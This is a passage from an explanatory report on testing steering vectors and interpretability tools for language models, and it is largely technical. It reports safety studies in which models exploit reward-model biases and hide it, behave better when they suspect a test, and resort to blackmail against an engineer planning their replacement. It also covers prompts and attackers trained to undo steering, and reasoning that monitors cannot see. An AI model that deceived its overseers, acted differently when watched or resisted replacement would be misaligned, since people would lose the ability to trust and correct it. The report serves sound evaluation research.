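The researchers published full verdicts for steering towards refusal on four models with two methods, difference of means and a method based on probes. All eight combinations failed the first test. On every model, difference of means passed the second test and the probe-based method failed it. Only difference of means on Gemma-7B passed the third test.

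That single pass is misleading. The hardest change was to put the question into a text encoding that these models probably can't read well:

| Model, steered with difference of means | Unsteered, plain prompt | Steered, plain prompt | Steered, encoded prompt | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
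| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

With encoded prompts, every model scored close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Gemma-7B kept the largest share of its original score because that score was the lowest. A method that had no effect on a model that guesses would keep 100%.

A better measure would be the gain over the unsteered model on the same changed prompt. For example, a prompt that assigned a role to Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the steered probability from 0.77 to 0.80, so the share remaining was 104%. But if the role alone raised the unsteered probability from 0.65 to 0.78, the gain from steering shrank from 0.12 to 0.02. The main table of stress results lists only steered scores, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

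Some of the largest reported drops are also doubtful. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, Ding and colleagues list identical plain-prompt results for hallucination and for accepting correction from people, even without steering. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it may explain why one method's reported accuracy on hallucination rose from 28% to 73% when they built its vector from a tenth of the examples.

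The October suite provides cleaner evidence, because it compares steered and unsteered answers in each language. The researchers built the steering methods with English data and then tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are the results for the smaller Gemma-2 model, on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Loss in following instructions, English | Loss in following instructions, other languages |
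|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Difference of means produced the concept equally well in all five languages, but in the new languages the steered answers drifted much further from the instruction, and the method kept only 46% of its gain in the combined score. An evaluator who measured only the concept would miss this loss. On the larger model the method kept 88% of its gain, so the size of the loss depends on the model.

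A method's results can also vary with the examples used to build it. Across five different sets of 24 examples per concept, A-PSR's gain in the combined score on the smaller model averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.12. An evaluator should therefore build a trained method more than once before calling it unreliable.

### Adding and subtracting concepts

Developers often suggest that users can combine concepts, and Guide Labs advertises this kind of concept algebra for Steerling-8B. Tests of single concepts can't support that claim.

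Even prompting has trouble controlling two concepts at once. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three models for texts at five levels of a concept, such as humour, and had a judge model rank the results. They calculated the correlation between the requested and judged orders, where 1 is perfect control and 0 is none. They then repeated the test while also requesting a fixed level of a second concept.

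Requesting a level of persuasiveness as well lowered the correlation for humour in stories from 0.81 to 0.36 on Llama 3.2-11B, but only from 0.92 to 0.90 on Qwen3-14B. Some concepts were hard to control even alone. Llama's correlation for clarity in arguments was already about zero, so adding politeness could not make control much worse.

Labroo and colleagues tested only prompts, so their results don't show that steering vectors interfere with each other. But an evaluator can use the same design to test steering, with prompting as the comparison. If both methods fail on a pair of concepts, the model may be bad at combining them.

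According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested two ideas that often go with it: that a longer steering vector means more of the same concept, and that the sum of two vectors means both concepts together. He found counterexamples to both. In one experiment, a single vector steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. In another, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

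A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a component in a later layer does nothing until a certain number in the hidden state exceeds 3, and then makes the model write about volcanoes. If the number starts at 0, a vector that adds 2 leaves the component off. Doubling the vector's strength adds 4 and switches the component on. Adding a second vector that also contributes 2 has the same effect, even though neither vector switches the component on alone at its original strength.

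One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, and ordinary ones may not. Hewitt replies that there is no reason to consider averages of hidden states or SAE features more natural, and that trained vectors steer better. He invites critics to define "natural" precisely. His reply is reasonable, but a deliberately built counterexample doesn't show how often ordinary vectors fail. He also accepts that some directions may work in the simple way.

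The claim that users can add and subtract concepts needs its own test, on randomly drawn pairs of concepts. The sums in Steerling-8B's concept module are exact, but Guide Labs steers by editing the layers below it, and the effects of two concepts are not guaranteed to add up after passing through the rest of the network.

For each pair of concepts, the evaluator steers with each concept alone and then with both together. If each concept appears in 80% of texts when used alone, and the two don't affect each other, both should appear in about 64% of texts when used together. A lower figure could mean that the concepts interfere, or just that the combined push is too strong, since two vectors of equal length at right angles add up to one 1.41 times as long. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator also combines each concept with a random vector of the same length as the other concept's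 vector. To test subtraction, the evaluator amplifies one concept while suppressing another, and checks that the first appears and the second doesn't.

### Prompts written to undo the steering

Users may also try to override steering on purpose, for example by looking for a prompt that brings back a topic the company has steered the model away from. Castillo and colleagues tested this with instructions that included text designed to remove the steered concept while leaving the answer readable. Their own model, Mancelle-3B, receives steering signals through a separate channel that conversation text can't write to.

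In one test, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score with one way of setting the signals and 88% with another. Steering by prompt kept only 26% on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 19% on SmolLM3-3B, but neither model had special training for steering. When the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size, to follow steering signals in its prompt, it kept 85% or 73%, depending on the format. Much of the advantage in this test may therefore come from training on steered conversations rather than from the separate channel.

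The channel seems to matter more against stronger attackers. An attacker trained for the purpose removed 2 of 37 steered concepts from Mancelle-3B with the first kind of signal and 1 of 33 with the second. On the specially trained Pythia, it removed 21 of 47 and 11 of 33, respectively. But when attackers could edit Mancelle-3B's internal numbers, they weakened its steering about as much as they weakened the other methods. Mancelle-3B also did slightly worse than Pythia on most ability tests, which the researchers attribute to repeated training data.

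The share of the steering effect that remains after an attack can mislead here too, because a method that barely steers has little effect to lose. The evaluator should report the scores before and after the attack, and count only concepts that steering clearly produced before it. Passing this test is necessary if a developer sells steering as a safety measure, but not if the developer claims only that it works for cooperative users.

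### What a strength sweep reveals

A strength sweep repeats the same test at several strengths. Suppose two methods succeed on these shares of texts:

| Strength | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 2.0 | 70% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 55% | 5% |

A benchmark that reports only the best setting would rank methods A and B equal. But if a new kind of prompt needs a slightly different strength, method A will still work on most texts and method B will mostly fail. For the same reason, Ding and colleagues preferred strengths in a stable range when several had similar scores.

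A sweep also shows whether stronger steering would help. Xu and colleagues found that on the most exact targets, such as using a particular string of characters, increasing the strength damaged the model's general abilities while the concept score often stayed low.

An evaluator should compare two methods' side effects at the same concept rating, because the same strength setting can have very different effects under different methods. In the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, difference of means used a strength of 1 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and a method based on the main direction of variation in the examples used 20. The latter cut accuracy on a reading test by 20 percentage points, while difference of means hardly changed it. Some of that damage might disappear if the evaluator reduced the strength of the more damaging method until both gave the same control.

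The sweep should include strengths above and below the recommended one, and the evaluator should read some texts at each. Given Hewitt's result, evaluators shouldn't assume that a stronger push produces more of the same concept. A judge that only looks for tenancy law would rate an ordinary answer and one that had switched to volcanoes both 0.

### A test matrix with pass rules

An evaluator can combine these tests for Steerling-8B by taking 100 concepts from the main sample in the earlier sampling plan, 25 from each frequency group. The evaluator uses the 30 practice concepts to choose one default setting for the whole library, then tests the 100 concepts at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times that setting.

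The evaluator tests each concept with 10 instructions in each of four forms: plain, reworded, translated into Spanish, and placed after a long text on another topic. As before, a concept passes in a given form if at least 8 of the 10 texts succeed. The evaluator publishes the following rules before generating any text. The thresholds are suggestions, and a medical product would need stricter ones.

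| What is tested | How | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 100 concepts, plain prompts, default strength | At least 80 concepts pass |
| Strength | The same prompts at 1.5 times the default | At least 60 concepts pass |
| Prompt type | The other three forms, default strength | Each form keeps at least 80% of the gain over no steering |
| Knowledge | 200 multiple-choice questions per concept, all four strengths | At the default, an average loss of at most 2 points, and no concept loses more than 15 |
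| Flattery and political views | 100 two-choice questions on each, all four strengths | At the default, an average change of at most 5 points, ignoring its direction |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 50 of each for 25 concepts, at the default and 1.5 times | At the default, neither harmful answers nor wrong refusals rise by more than 5 points |
| Pairs | 50 random pairs, default strength | Both concepts appear at least 80% as often as the single results predict |

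There are 100 × 4 × 4 × 10 = 16,000 steered texts. Running the same prompts without steering, with a plain request for the concept, and with a random direction adds 12,000. The pairs, the harmful requests and the harmless requests bring the total to about 35,000, less than half the number in the sampling plan. For the multiple-choice questions, the evaluator reads the answer from the output probabilities.

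The evaluator must apply the first rule before the others, because a method that does nothing would pass every test for side effects. If too few concepts satisfy that rule, the evaluator should still publish the other results but shouldn't count them in the method's favour.

The evaluator should also report the result for each rule, not just an overall verdict. If a method meets all seven standards but has a 5% chance of failing each test through bad luck, and the tests are independent, it has about a 30% chance of failing at least one. A single verdict would also hide what customers need to know. If 84 concepts pass on plain prompts but the gain in Spanish is only half as large, an English-speaking law firm could use the product, but a Spanish-speaking one should not.

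## Testing whether an explanation describes what the model computes

Steerling-8B could pass every rule in the test matrix and still give wrong explanations. Guide Labs presents concept scores as reasons for the model's output, such as that it wrote "tenant" because "tenancy law" was active. A bank that wants to know why a model advised against a loan needs such a reason to be true, and a steering test can't establish that it is.

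The label "tenancy law" implies both what activates the concept and how the concept affects the output. Steering tests only the effect on the output, because the tester sets the activation by hand. Suppose the concept is active whenever a text contains a postal address, as most tenancy agreements do. Amplifying it could still produce text about landlords, if its direction makes "landlord" and "lease" more likely. But the label would be wrong whenever the concept was activated by an address in an unrelated text, such as an invoice.

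*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a real mismatch of this kind. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer that adds a fixed direction to the hidden state, multiplied by the neuron's activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output towards "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John.

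Evaluators can also wrongly reject a correct label because the feature fails to steer behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour, so a correctly labelled feature may fail to do so if those connections are weak.

Explanations written in full sentences carry a further risk because people tend to believe them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once gave a Russian answer to an English message that mentioned vodka. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the switch to Russian did not depend on the word that seemed to explain it.

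### Predicting activations from the label

To test whether a label describes what activates a concept, the evaluator shows people or a judge model the label and some new passages, and asks them to predict which passages activate the concept.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tested descriptions of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model predicted from a neuron's description alone, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It also predicted strong activations token by token. Switching a neuron off damaged Qwen's predictions, and replacing the neuron's real activations with the judge's estimates repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The judge also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

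The 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test. Suppose the concept labelled "tenancy law" is actually active on every contract, and the test contains 50 tenancy agreements and 50 web pages that aren't contracts. Predictions based on the label would be correct for all 100 texts. If 50 employment contracts replaced the web pages, only 50 predictions would be correct, the same as guessing. Writing new texts that fit the label wouldn't reveal the error either, because a new tenancy agreement would also activate the concept.

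Tigges and colleagues also found that their descriptions were more precise for stronger activations. A test of Steerling-8B should therefore include passages with moderate activations.

For each concept, the evaluator could use 10 passages that activate it and 10 that instead activate its closest neighbour in the library. Someone guessing would get at least 16 of the 20 right less than 1% of the time. The passages should come from outside Guide Labs' annotated text, because training on that text pushed the activations to match the annotator.

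### Removing the named cause

An explanation should also predict what happens when its cause is gone, and the evaluator should write the prediction down before making the change.

To test an explanation from Steerling-8B, the evaluator has to remove what the concept's label refers to from the prompt. For example, to test whether "tenancy law" contributed to the prediction "tenant", the evaluator can change the rented flat in the prompt to a purchased one and leave the rest alone. If the activation of "tenancy law" doesn't fall, the label is wrong for this prompt. If the activation falls but "tenant" stays just as likely, the concept mattered less than the explanation suggests. Setting the concept to zero is simpler but doesn't test the explanation, because each logit is a sum of contributions and falls by exactly what the concept contributed, whatever its label.

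As a control, the evaluator changes an unrelated detail of about the same size, such as the city. If the control edits concepts instead, those concepts must be active, which most of the random concepts in the triage study were not.

A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret. If a model has three routes to an answer, blocking one may have no effect even though the model normally uses it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The evaluator can therefore remove all the named causes together and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of equally active concepts that the explanation doesn't name.

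### Trying the method on random directions and untrained models

Adebayo's experiment with the randomized image classifier suggests also applying the explanation method where there is nothing to explain. The evaluator picks 100 random directions in Steerling-8B's hidden states, collects the passages that score highest on each, and has a language model name each direction from its passages. A language model asked for a common theme will usually offer one. If these names predict new activations 60% of the time and Guide Labs' labels do so 65% of the time, the labels add very little.

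The evaluator can also repeat the naming on a copy of the model with random weights and measure how much better the trained model scores. The random copy's score won't fall to chance, because its hidden states still depend on the words in the input, so a name like "texts containing 'lease'" may predict well.

### Concept leakage

A label can pass these tests even when the concept's activation carries information the label doesn't mention, a problem called concept leakage. Leakage can arise because an activation is a number with many possible values, and training rewards a model for using any information that helps it predict the next word.

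Suppose "tenancy law" has the activations below. The output layer multiplies the activation by 10 to get the logit for "pursuant", and the only alternative, "under", has a fixed logit of 8.

| Text | About tenancy law | Written by | Activation | Probability of "pursuant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Lawyer | 0.9 | 73% |
| 2 | Yes | Tenant | 0.7 | 27% |
| 3 | No | Lawyer | 0.3 | Under 1% |
| 4 | No | Tenant | 0.1 | Under 1% |

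The concept detects tenancy law with an AUC of 100%. Among texts about tenancy law, its activation also indicates who wrote them, and the model uses this information to choose its words. An explanation that attributes the word "pursuant" only to tenancy law therefore omits the effect of the writer being a lawyer.

The evaluator can detect the leak with a probe that predicts a text's author from the activation alone. Without a leak, the probe should do no better than chance among texts with the same label, but here it would be right every time.

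To test whether the model uses the leaked information, the evaluator replaces each activation with the average for its label. Texts 1 and 2 both get 0.8, and the probability of "pursuant" becomes 50% for both. If this makes the model's predictions noticeably worse across many texts, the model was relying on more than the labels. In Steerling-8B, the evaluator has to keep the remainder fixed during this test, because the remainder would otherwise cancel the change.

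The lawyer's text may be more about tenancy law, in which case 0.9 is a fair score. To check this, people rate how much each text is about tenancy law, and the evaluator compares scores only between texts with equal ratings.

Small leaks of information through many concepts can add up. Suppose each concept's activation is a tenth of a standard deviation higher in texts by lawyers. One concept would separate lawyers from other authors with an AUC of only 0.53. A probe that combined 100 such concepts would reach 0.76, and one with 1,000 would reach 0.99, provided the concepts otherwise vary independently. The evaluator therefore has to give the probe all the activations at once. The evaluator should also compare it with a probe given only the correct labels, since those labels may themselves help identify lawyers, for example if "legal drafting" is a labelled concept.

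Developers can try to keep information apart during training. Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier kind of concept bottleneck whose training pushed the unlabelled directions toward right angles with the labelled ones. This may help, but it doesn't guarantee separation, because two concepts whose directions are at right angles can still activate in exactly the same texts. Guide Labs' concept contribution can't detect leakage because it measures only the size of a contribution, not the information the activation carries.

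### Describing hidden states in sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), released in May 2026, don't use a fixed list of concepts. An NLA describes a hidden state in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from copies of the model they wanted to study:

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record the hidden state at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way up the layers.
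2. A second copy, the describer, receives this hidden state in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third copy, the rebuilder, reads only the description and computes a hidden state from it.
4. Training rewards the describer when the rebuilt hidden state is close to the original, and adjusts the rebuilder to bring it closer.

An untrained describer produces nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They scored reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average hidden state and 1 is perfect. NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after this initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

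A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the hidden state, but not that its sentences are true. The describer and rebuilder could, for example, develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. When the researchers reworded the final versions' descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, the score dropped only slightly, which is good evidence against a code.

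False statements are a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. A mistake like this can help the rebuilder, because the name of a Korean chronicle still conveys roughly the right topic. When the researchers deleted statements one at a time, removing a true statement hurt reconstruction most, followed by a false but related one, then an unrelated one. Reconstruction improved during training, but the share of false statements stayed about the same. The descriptions became more informative on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. On one test, Opus 4.6's NLA went from 83% to 86%.

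A sentence about what the model suspects or intends is much harder to check than an invented chronicle, which anyone with the text can catch. The describer is a complete language model, so it might infer things that the hidden state doesn't represent. For example, if the hidden state represents an engineer, an affair and a planned shutdown, the describer could itself infer that this looks like a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend trusting general themes, and statements that recur at neighbouring tokens, over single details.

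The researchers also tested whether the described content affects the output. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and used the difference between the two as a steering vector. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is fairly weak evidence, because a vector built from text about mice could simply make "mouse" more likely.

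A second experiment avoided that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common than a random vector did. Neither word refers to odd or even numbers, so the description probably captured something the model was using. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the setup and didn't appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

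A stricter version of the rhyme test replaced the whole hidden state with one rebuilt from the edited description. This changed nothing on Opus 4.6. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the replacement consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

### Checking for suspicions that a model doesn't write down

Anthropic mainly wants to use NLAs to find things a model represents but doesn't write, such as the suspicion that it is being tested. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

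No one can directly check whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect that suspicion. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from the idea of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Each time, the NLA readings moved in the expected direction, or at least not in the wrong one. That supports reading a higher figure as more suspicion, but the 26% itself means little because the researchers counted a conversation if any one of 50 descriptions mentioned a test. A describer that wrongly mentioned tests once in 1,000 descriptions would flag about 5% of conversations.

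The blackmail test, in which the model learns compromising facts about an engineer who plans to replace it, allowed a more direct comparison. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the scenario looked like a test, and it did so in more conversations than the NLA flagged. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark did not mention the suspicion. An NLA can therefore miss a suspicion that the model has just stated.

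Outsiders can run their own checks because Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for several open-weight models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) presents the collaboration that put these NLAs on Neuronpedia. A simple test is to give the describer a random vector, or the hidden state from a different text, and see whether people can tell the resulting description from a real one. Training a new NLA is expensive but possible for a university. The main training stage for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 36 hours on 16 high-end graphics cards.

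### Planting the answer

Researchers can create a ground truth by training a model to misbehave in a known way, then asking auditors who haven't been told about the misbehavior to find it. Anthropic first trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It then trained the variant to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the variant encoded the fact that it was exploiting these biases.

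Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. This is progress, because auditors in earlier versions of the game needed the training data or an SAE trained on it. Auditors who could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, did well without an NLA and did no better with one.

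Several choices made the NLA's task easier than a real audit would be:

- The researchers put the NLA at a layer where earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer didn't mention reward models at all.
- The describer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had learned from the invented documents too. It may have recalled them itself instead of reading them from the hidden state. A describer built from a clean copy of Haiku 3.5 would help to tell these apart.
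- The auditor's task was to find the cause of the model's misalignment, so it knew that there was something to find. The result can't show how often an auditor with an NLA would accuse a harmless model.

A developer who runs many audits would also need a separate test to tell which reports were right. If each audit independently succeeds 13% of the time, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is 94%, but on average only about three of the 20 reports would be correct.

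Diff Mining, a method that extracts words that reveal what finetuning taught a model, can also find planted behaviour. It found more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted, without targeted questions, according to a project summary from MATS, an AI safety research programme.

An evaluator can plant known behaviours in Steerling-8B because its weights are public. For example, they could finetune five copies to recommend a lawyer whenever a prompt mentions a cat, and another five on ordinary text. Auditors would then try to identify which of the ten copies have the planted behaviour. An auditor who tossed a coin for each copy would sort them all correctly about once in 1,000 tries. The prompt highlights should mark the mention of a cat, but the concept scores might list only "legal advice", which describes the answer and not what triggered it. The planted behaviours should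 vary, since a quickly invented rule may be easier to find than one that emerged during ordinary training.

### Single neurons as a baseline

Researchers can study a model's neurons without the extra training that SAEs, concept modules and NLAs all need. Many stopped studying single neurons because one neuron is often active on unrelated inputs, but recent results are more encouraging. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons account for a model's behaviour as compactly as SAE features do. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

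*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on practical tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, which is a reason for caution when a developer says that suppressing a concept deletes it.

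A developer who advertises a new set of concepts should therefore show that it outperforms the best single neurons. For each concept in the main sample, the evaluator searches for a matching neuron on one set of texts, then compares the neuron with the concept on another. The two sets must be separate because a model has so many neurons (about 459,000 in Llama-3.1-8B) that some will match any concept by luck. The evaluator should also try neurons from an ordinary model of the same size, since Guide Labs' training may have made Steerling-8B's neurons easier to interpret.

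Some researchers at Goodfire argue that neurons already make models understandable, in which case beating this baseline matters less. In October 2026, Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In support, Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

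In an outside check, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every one of those neurons had an accurate label, a complete explanation of a single token would be far too long to read. The check didn't test the labels, so it doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job.

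### Why refuting is easier than confirming

Suppose "tenancy law" predicts a concept's activation correctly on 1,000 passages. "Texts containing the word 'lease'" might predict the same 1,000 activations. The two labels differ only on a passage about renting that avoids the word, or on one about a leased car, and an evaluator who hasn't thought of such passages can't tell which label is right. A single clear failure can rule out a label, while a thousand successes leave every label that makes the same predictions. (Failures need checking as well, because the edit may not have worked or the model may have had another route to the answer.)

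The same asymmetry applies to audits. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little". In the blackmail test, for example, the NLA did not detect a suspicion that the model had stated in writing.

Anthropic is also cautious about its own tools, and wrote in May that it tries to corroborate results from NLAs with independent methods before fully trusting them. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading a model's output and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and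 deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly.

Testing a method on planted answers is the closest an evaluator can get to confirming an explanation, but it shows only that the method can find behaviour like the planted kind. For a label in Steerling-8B's library, the evaluator can report which alternatives the tests ruled out and on how many passages. For example, the evaluator might report that tests on 100 passages ruled out the label's five nearest neighbours, and others could then try to overturn that result.

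## Repeating a developer's result on other models

Anyone can download Steerling-8B and test its concepts directly. But some of the best-known results on steering come from closed models such as Anthropic's Claude, whose hidden states outsiders can't read or edit. Outsiders can still apply the developer's method to an open-weight model and see whether they get the same result.

If outsiders repeat an experiment on other models and don't get the result the developer reported for Claude, there are at least three possible explanations. The original result may be wrong, it may be right about Claude but not about other models, or the outsiders may have set something up differently. We can't tell which from a failed rerun, so it can't show that the original result was false. It can show that the result doesn't generalise to every model, or that the published instructions aren't enough to reproduce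 it.

A successful rerun on another model is usually stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose a rerun succeeds 60% of the time if the original result is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. Someone who is 50% confident in the original result should become 86% confident after a success, but only drop to 31% after a failure. A failure is much stronger evidence if the developer claimed that the method works on language models in general.

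The evaluator can rule out some setup errors by first steering the new model towards an easy concept with a difference-of-means vector. Changing one thing at a time also helps. If the rerun uses a new model, SAE, set of prompts and judge model and fails, the evaluator can't tell which change caused the failure.

Outsiders can repeat Guide Labs' tests of Steerling-8B on the same weights, but they would have to train another model to try the company's method on it, as Barbiero and colleagues did on a very small scale.

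### Golden Gate Claude and the coffee feature

In May 2024 Anthropic put a modified Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours. Its researchers had found an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and held the feature's activation far above normal, so the model constantly brought up the bridge or answered as if it were the bridge. The demonstration became the most famous example of steering.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested the developer's two underlying claims, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that people can use these features to steer a model. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a published set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

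The researchers reproduced the basic result. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more active the closer a sentence was to the topic. When the researchers gave the model the words "My favorite drink is", it continued with margaritas and mojitos, but it continued with coffee once they turned up the coffee feature.

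Some other features didn't fit their labels:

| Label (shortened) | What the feature was active on |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure" in any sense, including in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" on its own |
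| Climate change | 97% of all tokens |

Steering with the first of these features had the effect expected from its activations rather than from its label. When the researchers turned the feature down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

The labels were also a poor guide to choosing between similar features. Layer 18 has five features about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues picked ten terms to suit each label. The matching feature was the most active in only two of the five groups of terms, while guessing would get one right on average.

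The right strength also varied by feature. The researchers used a setting of 2 for coffee, 10 for sadness and 15 for hypothetical phrases such as "would have". Setting a tennis feature to 1 changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and the model named tennis only at 2. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

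These results are evidence that a label can mislead, but they don't measure how often labels do. The 32 SAEs have about a million features in total, and Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand. They reasonably argue that a few easily found failures are concerning if people want to use the method for safety, but a customer would also want to know whether 2% or 60% of the labels are wrong.

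Anthropic could reply that its SAEs were much better. The largest had about 34 million features for a single layer, and larger SAEs tend to split broad features into narrower ones. For example, one San Francisco feature in an SAE with a million features split into eleven in the largest. An SAE that large might well have separate features for chemical and photographic exposure.

The steering method may differ too. As Ronge and colleagues describe it, they added a multiple of the feature's current activation, so a setting of 2 triples it. Anthropic set the activation to a multiple of the highest value found in its data. If a feature is at 0.1 on a given prompt and its highest known value is 4, the first method at 2 gives 0.3 and the second at 5 gives 20. A feature at zero would stay at zero under the first method. (Some of their examples work so well on unrelated prompts that the software may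 have done something else, and only the code could settle that.)

A Paris-based researcher tried to recreate the demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. The highest activation found for the chosen feature was 4.77. Anthropic had mentioned using 5 to 10 times the highest activation, which here would be about 24 to 48, but almost everything above 20 produced gibberish. The best strength was roughly twice the highest activation, and the usable range was narrow. The prompt "Who are you?" produced a claim to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and gibberish at 11. A request for business ideas produced a mention of the tower at 11 but not at 8.

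On 400 instructions not used for tuning, steering got a combined score of 0.44 out of 2 on AxBench's three ratings, compared with 1.67 for a prompt telling the model to mention the Eiffel Tower. Holding the activation at a fixed value and penalizing repeated words improved the steered text, but steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once barely helped.

This test covered one concept on one small model, so it doesn't show that Golden Gate Claude was a fluke. Sonnet may withstand stronger steering. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have published comparable scores for its demonstration, so nobody can say whether it would have scored much higher than 0.44.

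The reruns confirmed that some SAE features can steer a model, so Anthropic doesn't need to prove this again. Anyone who wants to rely on the features' labels, or to use features as a safety control, has to show how often the labels or the steering fail on randomly chosen features.

### Steering away the suspicion of being tested

Anthropic also uses steering in its safety tests. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, so researchers steer it away from the suspicion and see whether its behaviour gets worse. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that they did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SAE features related to evaluations and with pairs of texts, such as one presenting a scenario as fiction and one as real. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of tests without steering and in 8% with it.

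The 8% is a good estimate of what the model would do outside a test only if the vector removed the suspicion and did nothing else. The true figure could be lower if the vector also made the model more aggressive, or higher if it made the model more cautious.

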